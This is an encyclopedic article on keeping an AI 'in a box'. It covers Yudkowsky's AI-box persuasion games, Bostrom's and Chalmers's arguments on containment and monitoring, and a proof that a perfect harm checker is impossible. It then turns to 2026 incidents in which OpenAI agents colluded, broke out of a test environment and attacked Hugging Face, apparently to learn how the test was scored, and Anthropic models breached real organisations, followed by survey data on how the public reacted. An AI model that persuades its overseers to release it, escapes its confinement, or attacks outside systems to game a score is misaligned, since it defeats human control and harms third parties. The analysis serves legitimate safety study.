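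As a safeguard, Good (1962) wanted there to be eventually only one of these "futuristic oracles", controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. By 1970 he doubted that people could rely on switching off the power. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes his reasoning: a machine that advises people could influence who its operators are, so people should watch its "motivation" as they do with politicians. The worry that the operators are the weak point later dominated the debate about boxing.

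In 1973, Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking the data a user had entrusted to it. Computer security researchers call this the "confinement problem", but they did not expect the program to argue with its users.

The American engineer Eric Drexler connected confinement with superhuman AI in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book mainly about nanotechnology, or building things molecule by molecule. Drexler proposed sealed laboratories where people could experiment safely with tiny machines that could copy themselves. Information could pass in and out of these laboratories, but physical objects could not. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) attributes to him a similar plan for AI, in which people would confine a superhuman machine physically or with rules, then examine its results and use them safely.

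In an essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that machines would soon exceed human intelligence and that nobody could foresee what would follow. He called confining them "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being shut in their own houses, with limited contact with masters who thought a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also free the prisoner.

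The story is persuasive, but it isn't proof, because it relies on readers agreeing that enough time to think would make escape possible. Vinge also objected to Drexler's rules because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. The same objection could apply to a box, even if the AI inside could not escape.

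### The mailing lists

The argument continued on the email list of the Extropians, futurists who hoped technology would greatly extend human life and intelligence. The list began in 1991, and Muehlhauser credits it with many ideas that later appeared in the work of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Vinge joined in, as a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) shows. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so it's uncertain who first wrote about an AI in a box.

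The phrase was in use by 9 December 1998, when Brian Atkins asked the list about secure containment. Many members seemed to believe that an AI would break out no matter what people did, which he found far-fetched. Fabulich (1998) replied that the AI would realise that it was "in a box" and that people could let it out. It would only have to convince a few of them, and wouldn't need to hack through every defence.

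Another member, Billy Brown, listed six problems with containment, three about computer security and three about people, and said he had thought of them in fifteen minutes and was only human. Atkins (1998) wasn't convinced. He described a company that keeps its AI in a secure building, cut off from the internet and all other computers, with very strict procedures for the staff who deal with it. He thought this should work unless some "silly plot device" of the kind seen on television intervened. Two years later he helped Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to superintelligence.

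Other members also defended containment. In October 2000, James Rogers argued that an AI has to obey the same laws of physics as everyone else, and that a restricted AI would still be extraordinarily useful. Fabulich (2000) agreed that people could, in principle, prevent an AI from communicating at all, but said this would turn it into "a giant space heater". An AI is useful only if somebody uses its answers, so every useful box needs an opening and a person to watch it.

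In June 2001 Carl Feynman raised a related problem on SL4, a smaller list that Yudkowsky had started for people already comfortable with such ideas. Feynman wrote that keeping an AI locked up forever was easy, but that people also had to be able to release it and to know when to do so. If the AI seemed kind and useful, outsiders would demand its release, and it would need no mysterious power over minds. In his story the pressure involves a whole society rather than one gatekeeper, which the later experiment didn't try to imitate.

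Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was a persistent critic of boxing. In December 1999, when he was 20, he imagined guarding an AI on an isolated computer that could only display text (Yudkowsky, 1999). He expected to lose eventually if the AI was allowed to talk to him. He mocked the "AI-in-a-box faction", but he also wrote that letting the AI out was the right thing to do, and that he would do so immediately because he was its friend.

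By June 2001, Yudkowsky was working on how to make an AI deserve that friendship. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) left open whether such a mind would be helpful or hostile, and described how to design a benevolent one. He had changed his opinion of what should happen to the AI, but he still expected the box to fail.

### "I can always just say no"

Yudkowsky kept meeting people who accepted that an AI might be brilliant but were certain it couldn't persuade them. In July 2002 he turned their argument into a short dialogue and posted it to the Extropians list (Yudkowsky, 2002, *AI-Box Experiments*). One person suggests sealing an AI in hardware with a single communication channel to its programmers. The other answers that an AI smarter than humans would convince them to let it out. "No matter what it says, I can always just say no," the first replies, and the second proposes to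 test this.

In the AI-box experiment, one person plays the boxed AI and another plays the gatekeeper. They type to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can decide beforehand never to open the box. If the AI is still inside at the end, the person playing it pays the gatekeeper a small sum.

In March 2002, Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell, with $10 at stake, and Russell let him out. In July he played David McFadzean for $20. McFadzean knew about Russell's decision but didn't regard it as proof, and he couldn't imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to change his mind. He let Yudkowsky out too. According to Yudkowsky (2002), this took about four hours; a gatekeeper has to listen for two and may choose to continue.

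The players had agreed on only two rules for these games, secrecy and the minimum time. Afterwards Yudkowsky published a fuller set and said that he had followed the rules for the AI's side voluntarily in both games. The main ones are:

- The person playing the AI can't offer or threaten anything in the real world.
- The gatekeeper must really decide to release the AI. Tricking them into typing the words doesn't count.
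- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse for any reason or none, and can even drop out of character.
- If the gatekeeper tests something within the story, such as a cure for cancer, the person playing the AI decides the result. The gatekeeper is free to ignore it.
- There is one gatekeeper, who can't consult friends or a committee and who has the final say in any dispute about the rules.
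- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

The last rule, which kept the conversations secret, made the experiment famous. When a list member asked to see them, Yudkowsky (2002) refused because he expected readers to say that they wouldn't have been convinced. He thought that if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to believe that it couldn't happen to them. He joked that he also didn't want anyone else to have "the human root password" (a root password gives complete control of a computer). His published rules add that secrecy spares both players embarrassment.

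Secrecy also made the results hard to believe. On the internet forum Something Awful, people couldn't understand why anyone would give up $10 when they could type "no" every few minutes while reading other websites. One poster suspected that the tests were fake or that Yudkowsky was an evil genius. Yudkowsky later gave a single hint, that he had used no clever trick and had done it "the hard way".

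### The three later games

Yudkowsky's page about the experiment still lists only two games, both of which he won. In a 2008 essay he described three more that he had never got around to adding. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. His condition for playing had been that his opponent sincerely believed even a superhuman AI would fail. He didn't think these people did, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, won the first of the three games and lost the other two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

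Online discussions by people close to the games name the later gatekeepers, so the full record looks like this:

| Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nathan Russell, March 2002 | $10, which the gatekeeper gives up by opening the box | Released |
| David McFadzean, July 2002 | $20, on the same terms | Released |
| Carl Shulman | Apparently thousands of dollars, which the gatekeeper pays for opening the box | Released |
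| Russell Wallace | Apparently thousands, on the same terms | Kept in |
| D. Alex | Apparently thousands, on the same terms | Kept in |

Anyone who reads only Yudkowsky's page will think that he won every time. He disclosed his losses himself in an essay, so he wasn't hiding them, but the effect is much the same for readers who never find it.

### What the games prove

Michael Wiik, a member of the Extropians list, called the experiment ridiculous. He asked what it could prove when the person playing the AI might lie, even about accepting the rules. Yudkowsky (2002) answered that the gatekeeper has to announce the release, so the AI's side can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. He added that he only wanted to show that people were wrong when they kept saying they couldn't imagine anything that would persuade them.

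If the players reported them honestly, the first two games refuted the claim that nobody could be persuaded to release the AI, since one release is enough to do so. McFadzean's game is the more impressive because Russell's example had already warned him. Being certain that one would always refuse is evidently not a reliable sign that one will.

Five games are too few to show how often gatekeepers would give in. Gatekeepers released the AI in three of them, and if the games were a random sample, an exact 95% confidence interval for the release rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The results are therefore compatible with gatekeepers who refuse five times out of six and with gatekeepers who nearly always give in.

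Even that wide range understates the uncertainty, because the players weren't a random sample. They volunteered, at least some of them belonged to the same small circle of futurists, and one man played the AI every time. People who enjoy debating superintelligence may take an argument more seriously than a guard under orders never to open a door. On the other hand, the early gatekeepers had publicly declared that they couldn't be persuaded, which should have made giving in more embarrassing.

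Hal Finney, a computer scientist on the list, admired the results but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had really been. He suggested that other people should first question the gatekeepers in public and give them reasons to keep the box shut. This would have let outsiders see how determined a gatekeeper was at the start, rather than take it on trust. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time.

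The later games make Finney's question more important. Shulman, the only gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky when thousands of dollars were at stake, wrote afterwards that he had intended to be indifferent to the money and was mainly curious about the methods. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't win against anyone with a real reason outside the game to keep him in, such as money or status. The results fit this view, since Yudkowsky was released in both games with small stakes but in only one of the three with large stakes. But if the three releases had fallen at random among the five games, the first two games would both have ended in release 30% of the time, so the pattern could easily be chance.

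Someone replying to Shulman argued that high stakes can make the game less realistic, because a bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the AI, even if they believe that releasing it would be best for the imaginary world. Shulman accepted that real gatekeepers would have reasons in both directions, since they would fear a disaster but might also believe that the AI could do enormous good. No sum of money can reproduce both motives, and the people running the low-stakes games hardly tried to.

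The person playing the AI raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky was standing in for something much more intelligent than himself, so his successes may understate what a superintelligence could do. But his gatekeepers knew they were talking to a man and that nobody would die if they lost. We can't tell which of these differences matters more, and more games between humans wouldn't settle it.

Because the conversations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether whatever persuaded Russell and McFadzean would also persuade an employee at a real laboratory, or whether it worked only because they were playing a game. Independent readers who had promised to keep the conversations secret could have answered that without publishing them. This would have been consistent with Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy, although the published rules would have required both players to agree.

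Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He also suggested variants that he didn't have time to run, including one in which an AI must persuade a committee. The original rules forbid committees, so the games tested only the willpower of one person acting alone. Shulman thought the games provided a little evidence but didn't show that boxing in a broader sense was useless.

Colin Hales, another list member, raised a different objection. He thought that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box in the first place. Yudkowsky (2002) mostly agreed, but he expected people to propose either a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or an AI that learned about the world before being locked up. He argued that none of these details would matter if humans couldn't keep an AI in.

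Yudkowsky (2002) also objected to treating the experiment as ordinary role-play. He explained that role-play should give both sides a fair chance of winning, whereas in the experiment it would have been a legitimate result if the AI's side had no chance. By that standard, the two losses are as much a part of the evidence as the releases, though less surprising. They show that at least two people could say no to Yudkowsky.

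### A book, a film and a comic

For its first decade, the experiment was known mainly to people who read about AI and the future online. Three works from 2014 brought AI boxing to a much larger audience. The most serious was *Superintelligence* by Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at the University of Oxford. *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, calls it a readable overview of what everyone in the field had been thinking until then.

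Bostrom discussed boxing in a chapter about controlling a superintelligence, alongside other ways to limit an AI's abilities and ways to shape its goals. He distinguished physical containment, which restricts what the AI can do to the outside world, from limits on the information it can send out. Readers could consider boxing as one precaution among several without deciding whether Yudkowsky's games were convincing. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August while warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

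Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* was first shown in December 2014. Caleb, a young programmer at a technology company, wins a week at the remote home of its head, Nathan. Nathan asks him to judge whether Ava, a robot he keeps locked behind glass, has a mind. Caleb decides to help her escape, and Nathan reveals that the real test was whether Ava could get Caleb to help her. She then escapes, leaving Nathan dead and Caleb locked inside the house.

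*AI in a Box Experiment*, a blog post about Yudkowsky's games, connects them with the film *Ex Machina*. Caleb acts as a gatekeeper without knowing it, whereas Russell and McFadzean knew what the AI's side was trying to do. Much of the audience's sympathy for the film's AI depends on her woman's face and body, but Yudkowsky's gatekeepers saw only text. The film keeps the idea that the weakest part of a box is the person outside it, but changes nearly everything about how that person decides.

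Randall Munroe's webcomic xkcd joked about the argument in November 2014. In the strip "AI-Box Experiment", a man explains that a superintelligent AI could convince anyone of anything, so nobody could contain it if it could talk. His friend immediately opens the box. The AI floats out, complains that it liked being inside, and soon frightens the two men into putting it back.

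## Could a superintelligence be kept in a box?

Role-plays between humans can't settle whether a box would hold a superintelligence, and no superintelligence exists to test. The debate is therefore about what confinement has to achieve and whether it could, in principle, work against a far more capable mind.

### Limiting abilities and shaping goals

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the methods of control into two classes. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by boxing it or deliberately running it on weak hardware. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals so that it wouldn't cause harm even if it could. Asimov's Three Laws are a fictional example of motivation selection.

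Limits on a system's abilities work only until it finds a way round them, and a superintelligence would be better at finding one than the people who set the limits. A system whose goals give it no reason to escape won't look for a way out, but those goals are hard to specify. A superintelligence told to maximise happiness might replace living things with computer simulations of happy thoughts because it calculated that this was the most efficient method.

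Bostrom treats boxing as a supplement, or "icing on the cake". It is fairly easy to add, suits many kinds of AI and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that wouldn't have happened without it. But it makes the system less useful and may make its owners overconfident. He also stresses that people must have some method of control in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be able to stop them from adding one.

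A box could supplement efforts to give a superintelligence good goals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its makers give it bad goals, and a 10% chance that the box fails to hold it if they do. The box would then cut the risk from 10% to 1%. These numbers are invented, and the second is more doubtful. If boxes nearly always fail against a superintelligence, the risk stays close to 10%.

### Safe but useless

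A superintelligence that couldn't communicate at all would be harmless but useless, like Fabulich's "giant space heater". But anything a superintelligence tells people may influence what they do. Suppose doctors ask it for a cancer drug and it gives them a recipe. If they make the drug, the system has affected the world through them, but if they refuse to act on any of its answers, it is of no use to them.

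Bostrom thinks scientists could not avoid this dilemma by watching the system without asking it anything. What they see will affect what they do next, so the system is no longer isolated once they look. If it expected to be watched, it could behave in whatever way was most likely to get the response it wanted.

Restricting what the system can say makes it less influential and less useful. A single yes or no can only choose between two possibilities, but twenty can pick out one from more than a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). People who ask twenty questions probably intend to act on the answers.

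The dilemma is less severe when people can check the answer. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them in a minute. Many of the questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence, such as how to end poverty, have answers that are harder to check.

### Chalmers and the "leakproof singularity"

The philosopher David Chalmers developed the dilemma in a 2010 article on the singularity, his term for an intelligence explosion like the one Good described. He considered creating AI inside a simulated world, where it could act freely without directly affecting ours. If nothing could leak out, people could study the AI and decide whether it was safe to release. Chalmers called this ideal the "leakproof singularity".

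He had sounded more hopeful in a talk the year before. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of the talk, he presented simulated worlds as the safest route to very advanced AI, one that would let people control the effects of an intelligence explosion. In the article, he concluded that the ideal was unattainable.

He argues that some information must leave the simulated world, because people must at least observe it. They would presumably also keep some means of releasing the AI, since many of its benefits would depend on access to our world, so its confinement would rest on a human decision. If the AI could talk to its makers, it could describe the diseases it would cure and the people who would die while its makers hesitated. If it couldn't talk to them but had read human texts, it could still learn enough psychology to persuade observers by its behavior to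 let it out.

To keep a superintelligence in a box, people would have to stop information from getting in as well as out. Chalmers thought they could never do this completely, because the AI could learn something about its makers from how they had designed its world. He wrote that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will".

Chalmers was describing an extreme case. *The Singularity*, his later reply to 26 commentaries on the article, defines the most advanced kind of AI as one as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He thought confinement was more likely to work with earlier, less capable systems.

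The weakest part of the argument is the step from great intelligence to success at persuasion. Some tasks have limits that intelligence can't overcome. For example, nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, because correct play guarantees at least a draw. Similarly, some gatekeepers may be impossible to persuade, even for a superintelligence that understood them perfectly. Chalmers makes it plausible that most people could be persuaded, but he doesn't prove that everyone could.

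### Why one firm gatekeeper is not enough

Even if some gatekeepers would never give in, a useful AI would probably talk to many people over many years, and it would need to persuade only one of them. Suppose each conversation carries a 0.1% chance of release, and the result of one doesn't change the chances in any other. The chance of at least one release in 1,000 conversations is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

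The table shows the chance of at least one release for other numbers of conversations, and for gatekeepers who are ten times as reliable.

| Independent conversations | 0.1% chance of release in each | 0.01% chance of release in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

More reliable gatekeepers help, but holding ten times as many conversations cancels out the improvement. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how likely a superintelligence would be to persuade anyone.

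Real conversations would probably not be independent, which could make a release much more or much less likely. Suppose the gatekeepers all have the same training and think so alike that either all of them would give in or none would. If each has a 0.1% chance of giving in, the chance of a release is 0.1%, however many gatekeepers there are. Suppose instead that exactly one of 1,000 gatekeepers is certain to give in, but nobody knows which. Each has a 0.1% chance of being that person, but a release is certain once the AI has talked to them all.

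An AI that learned from its failures could also become more persuasive. If its chance of release rose steadily from 0.1% in the first conversation to 0.3% in the thousandth, the chance of at least one release would be about 86%. But gatekeepers can learn too, and warnings from colleagues might make them harder to persuade.

The same reasoning applies to a world with many boxes, since one careless owner could let an AI out however careful the others are. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that people should never let an AI out of its box. Chalmers doubts this because he thinks somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. In his view, even a perfect box would only postpone the need to get an AI's goals right.

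### Could a program check whether an AI is dangerous?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program could correctly determine in every case whether an AI would do harm. Such a program would be an appealing replacement for human gatekeepers, who get tired and can be persuaded. The proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

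Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. To see why, suppose that someone had a perfect tester. They could write a program that applies the tester to its own code, then runs forever if the tester predicts that it will stop, and stops if the tester predicts that it will run forever. The tester would be wrong either way, so no perfect tester can exist.

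The proof about harm has five steps:

1. Suppose that a harm checker exists. For any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program, called T, and ask whether it ever stops. T only calculates and has no contact with the outside world, so running it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
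4. The new program does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
5. Give the new program to the harm checker. If the checker reports harm, T stops. If it reports no harm, T runs forever.

The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Since nothing can do that, no such checker can exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program and that its input could be as complicated as the state of the world. They count a system as containable only if some strategy would stop it whenever it was going to do harm and otherwise let it act. That strategy would need a perfect harm checker, so they conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence in this sense.

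### The limits of the proof

The proof rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it was easy to exaggerate. The Max Planck Society, a German research organisation where two of the researchers worked, announced it under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

The argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* doesn't rule out a proof that a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a program whose behaviour anyone can predict, because it displays "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER also points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

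Computer scientists have also proved whether particular programs will ever stop, although no general method works for every program. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. An early version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) used busy beavers to illustrate how hard prediction can be. The record for one small size was 4,098 symbols, but about 40 other programs of that size had not been proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that the record couldn't be beaten.

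The proof also doesn't rule out a cautious checker that refuses every program it can't verify. Such a checker could avoid approving any harmful program, but it would also reject some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods are possible, though they say even the best would leave a small error rate. A cautious checker's errors could all be rejections of harmless programs. This brings back the dilemma of usefulness, because a checker that refuses nearly everything is safe but leaves people with little they can use.

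The more practical question is therefore how much people could verify. Alfonseca and colleagues are pessimistic because existing methods suit restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would have to deal with problems as open-ended as epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that engineers could design an advanced AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs and is easier to check, but it accepts that the consequences of running a complex AI may still be very hard to predict in practice.

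The proof also assumes that a computer has unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could find out whether a program running on it alone would ever stop by waiting until it either stopped or repeated a state. This is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, so an argument of this kind would apply to people too. Alfonseca made a similar comparison when he spoke to Yuan (2021) about AI that only equals humans, asking whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. Societies live with that uncertainty. According to the 2016 version of the paper, people also use phone apps without proof that they are harmless, but the same practical confidence may not be justified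 with a superintelligence.

### Would it want to get out?

Chalmers's conclusion applies only to an AI that wants to escape, and Yann LeCun argues that an AI need not want to. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that animals have a drive to survive because they evolved, and that intelligence doesn't by itself create a wish to dominate. AI did not evolve as animals did, so on this view people who expect it to resist confinement are wrongly assuming that anything intelligent has an animal's drives.

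Bostrom argues that a machine could have a reason to escape without any instinct for freedom. Many goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and nearly all are harder to achieve after being switched off. For example, an AI told to find as many prime numbers as possible could find more by using computers outside the box. Even a system whose only goal was to answer questions accurately might have a reason to make sure that people asked it easy ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 left their test environment without needing a survival instinct.

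LeCun's view is more convincing for limited goals. Escape is less useful to a system that has to answer one question and then stop than to one that has to keep finding more prime numbers. But somebody has to give the system such a limited goal and make sure that it has adopted it. LeCun's optimism therefore depends on successfully shaping machines' goals, a task that boxing was supposed to make less urgent.

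### Time and warning

People who expect a box to fail eventually can still have good reasons to use one. Chalmers thought it was almost certainly safer to start AI in a simulated world than to give it a body in ours, because people would probably have at least some time to study early systems before those systems could control anything outside. If they found something worrying, they could keep the AI isolated and work on a different one. They could also slow it down. He preferred this to switching it off because he thought ending a simulation full of conscious minds would be a form of genocide.

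A box can also provide warning. If an early system tried to escape and failed, its makers would learn that something was wrong with its goals before they built a more capable version. Good behaviour would be less informative, because a system able to plan ahead might behave well just to be released. Bostrom therefore doubts that people could establish that a superintelligence was safe by watching it in a box. He also points out that a warning is useful only if people respond to it properly, and managers in a hurry might make a token change and switch the system back on.

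## How did the public react when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

In 2026, people who had known runaway AI only from films and arguments had real events to react to. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). News reports also described an OpenAI agent that opened non-public files at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

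### How the cases differ from the thought experiment

The AI box thought experiment usually involves one superintelligence that persuades a gatekeeper to release it. The agents of 2026 were far less capable and had no gatekeeper to persuade. Anthropic said its tests had been misconfigured, so its models could reach real organisations partly because people had made mistakes. The incidents are therefore evidence about computer security, which made up half of Billy Brown's 1998 list of containment problems, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a determined person could refuse to release a superintelligence.

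The attack on Hugging Face also involved many agents, whereas most debates about boxing had imagined a single AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

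The agents weren't strictly unrestrained, because OpenAI could still contain them once it knew what they had done. But a company can't use an off switch in time if it doesn't know that anything is wrong. OpenAI connected the agents with the attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* notes that neither company knew at first.

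### "Escaped", "rogue" and "incident"

Journalists described these events in different ways. The Straits Times wrote that OpenAI's agents "escaped a controlled test", and Fortune also used "escaped" in a September headline about a later case. When OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face attack in August, Fortune called it a "rogue AI attack", while OpenAI titled its own report the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anadolu Agency wrote that Anthropic's models had "breached" organisations, and the Press Trust of India wrote that an OpenAI agent had "bypassed" internet restrictions.

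The word "escaped" can suggest that the agents wanted to be free, while "breached" and "bypassed" describe what they did without suggesting why. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. They were still trying to do well in the test, so they wanted freedom at most as a means to that end.

The word "escape" is still defensible, because a dog that follows a smell out of the garden has escaped even if it wasn't seeking freedom. Bostrom's argument for expecting a machine to leave its box doesn't depend on the machine wanting freedom either.

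"Rogue" is more misleading. It correctly implies that the agents acted without permission, but it also suggests that they had rejected their instructions. OpenAI had set them a hacking task, and they hacked a target outside the limits. A comparison with Skynet from *The Terminator* would be much more misleading, since METR's explanation involves no hostility to people.

Bland words, which companies have an obvious reason to prefer, can also mislead. "Incident" is vague enough to describe a power cut, and "misconfigured" draws attention to the settings of a test rather than to a model that attacked real organisations when it had the chance.

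It's unclear how much any of this affected readers. In Young and Carpenter's survey on autonomous weapons, the phrase "killer robots" made no difference to support for a ban. The Quinnipiac University Poll's September press release began by mentioning warnings about "rogue AI agents", but the phrase isn't in the poll's question about human survival, which Roser quotes in full. The press release can't have influenced the answers, though earlier news coverage may have.

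### Which polls could have picked up a reaction?

Several of the best surveys of 2026 came too early to measure the public's reaction to that summer's events. According to Roser, Gallup interviewed people in early May, Pew Research Center finished about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center finished on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. Pew didn't publish some of its results until September, so readers could easily have mistaken them for a reaction to the summer's events.

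YouGov, which polls an online panel of volunteers, asked Americans before and after the agents left their test environments whether they were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% were by September 2026. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed.

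The table compares this series with other repeated questions. Gallup's is included because its increase came entirely before the attack.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov: liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | +19 |
| YouGov: conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | −1 |
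| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | +8 |

The 19-point increase YouGov found among liberals is the largest, but it covers about three years. If it was steady, it amounted to roughly half a point a month, or about one point in the two months after the attack. Most of it could also have come at the end, and two readings aren't enough to tell which happened.

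The incidents alone are unlikely to explain the whole rise in concern. Both liberals and conservatives could read about Hugging Face, yet only liberals had become more worried. Liberals may have paid more attention to the news or trusted it more. Or AI may have become a party issue, with conservatives following a president who favours fast development. The party divide had started before the attack, since Pew found in June that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

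YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Pessimism was already common well before the summer. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative, and 16% entirely or mostly positive.

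The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 39% was the highest since the question was first asked in March, but it was only three points above August's. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's had about as many, a gap that large would appear more than one time in ten even if opinion hadn't changed. The August poll was also taken after the July attack, so it doesn't measure opinion before the attack. About half of the September respondents gave neither a positive nor a negative answer.

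Quinnipiac asked its question at better times, four months before the attack and again more than two months after it. The share of people expecting harm fell by two points, too little to distinguish from no change. If both polls had a margin of error of about 3.3 points, the true change could range from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. That range includes a small increase in pessimism, but not a jump like the 14 points that Pew recorded in the months after ChatGPT's debut.

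The wording may explain why this measure didn't change. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, which weren't affected by a break-in at a company most of them had never heard of. Someone could become much more afraid that AI will get out of control without expecting it to make their own work or shopping worse. A question about control, asked in the same words in March and September, would have been a better test of that fear.

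### Single polls from the autumn

Two other polls describe opinion after the incidents but give no earlier figures for comparison. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. AP-NORC interviewed the 2,140 respondents on 24–28 September, just as OpenAI was pausing its training again, and published the results on 8 October.

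In May, before the incidents, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's later figure was lower, but that doesn't show that the incidents made Americans calmer, because AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, while YouGov's members volunteer, and the two differ in other ways. The results for Democrats were almost the same (77% and 76%), but the figure for Republicans was 68% in YouGov's poll and 54% in AP-NORC's. That could be a real shift among Republicans or a difference between the panels.

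The other is the October survey by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), which questioned 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, with a margin of error of two points. The 73% who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems included majorities of every party and age group, according to ABC News. More people rated hacking as a high risk than any other danger, including job losses, and hacking was also what the agents had done that summer. This fits the idea that the incidents made people more worried about hacking in particular. But people already had plenty of reasons to worry about hackers, and a single survey can't show whether the share had risen.

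Opinion divided more along party lines over extinction, which 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans considered a high risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports on a survey for the news organisation Politico in which 17% of Americans, with equal shares on the left and right, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The first two groups add up to 37%, close to the roughly one third of Americans who express the strong form of the fear in other polls.

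After a summer in which AI agents acted without permission, Americans still worried more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in its September survey by YouGov, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac found the same order that month.

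### Why timing alone can't show a cause

Even if public fear had risen sharply in every poll between June and September, the incidents would be only one of several possible causes, because so much else happened in the same weeks.

In early September a researcher left Anthropic, saying that AI might be on course to wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September, and the leaders of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed with him. The London firm Public First began polling for Politico the next day. Reuters/Ipsos, YouGov, CBS News, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC also published or conducted polls in the second half of the month, so their respondents had heard these warnings as well as news about agents.

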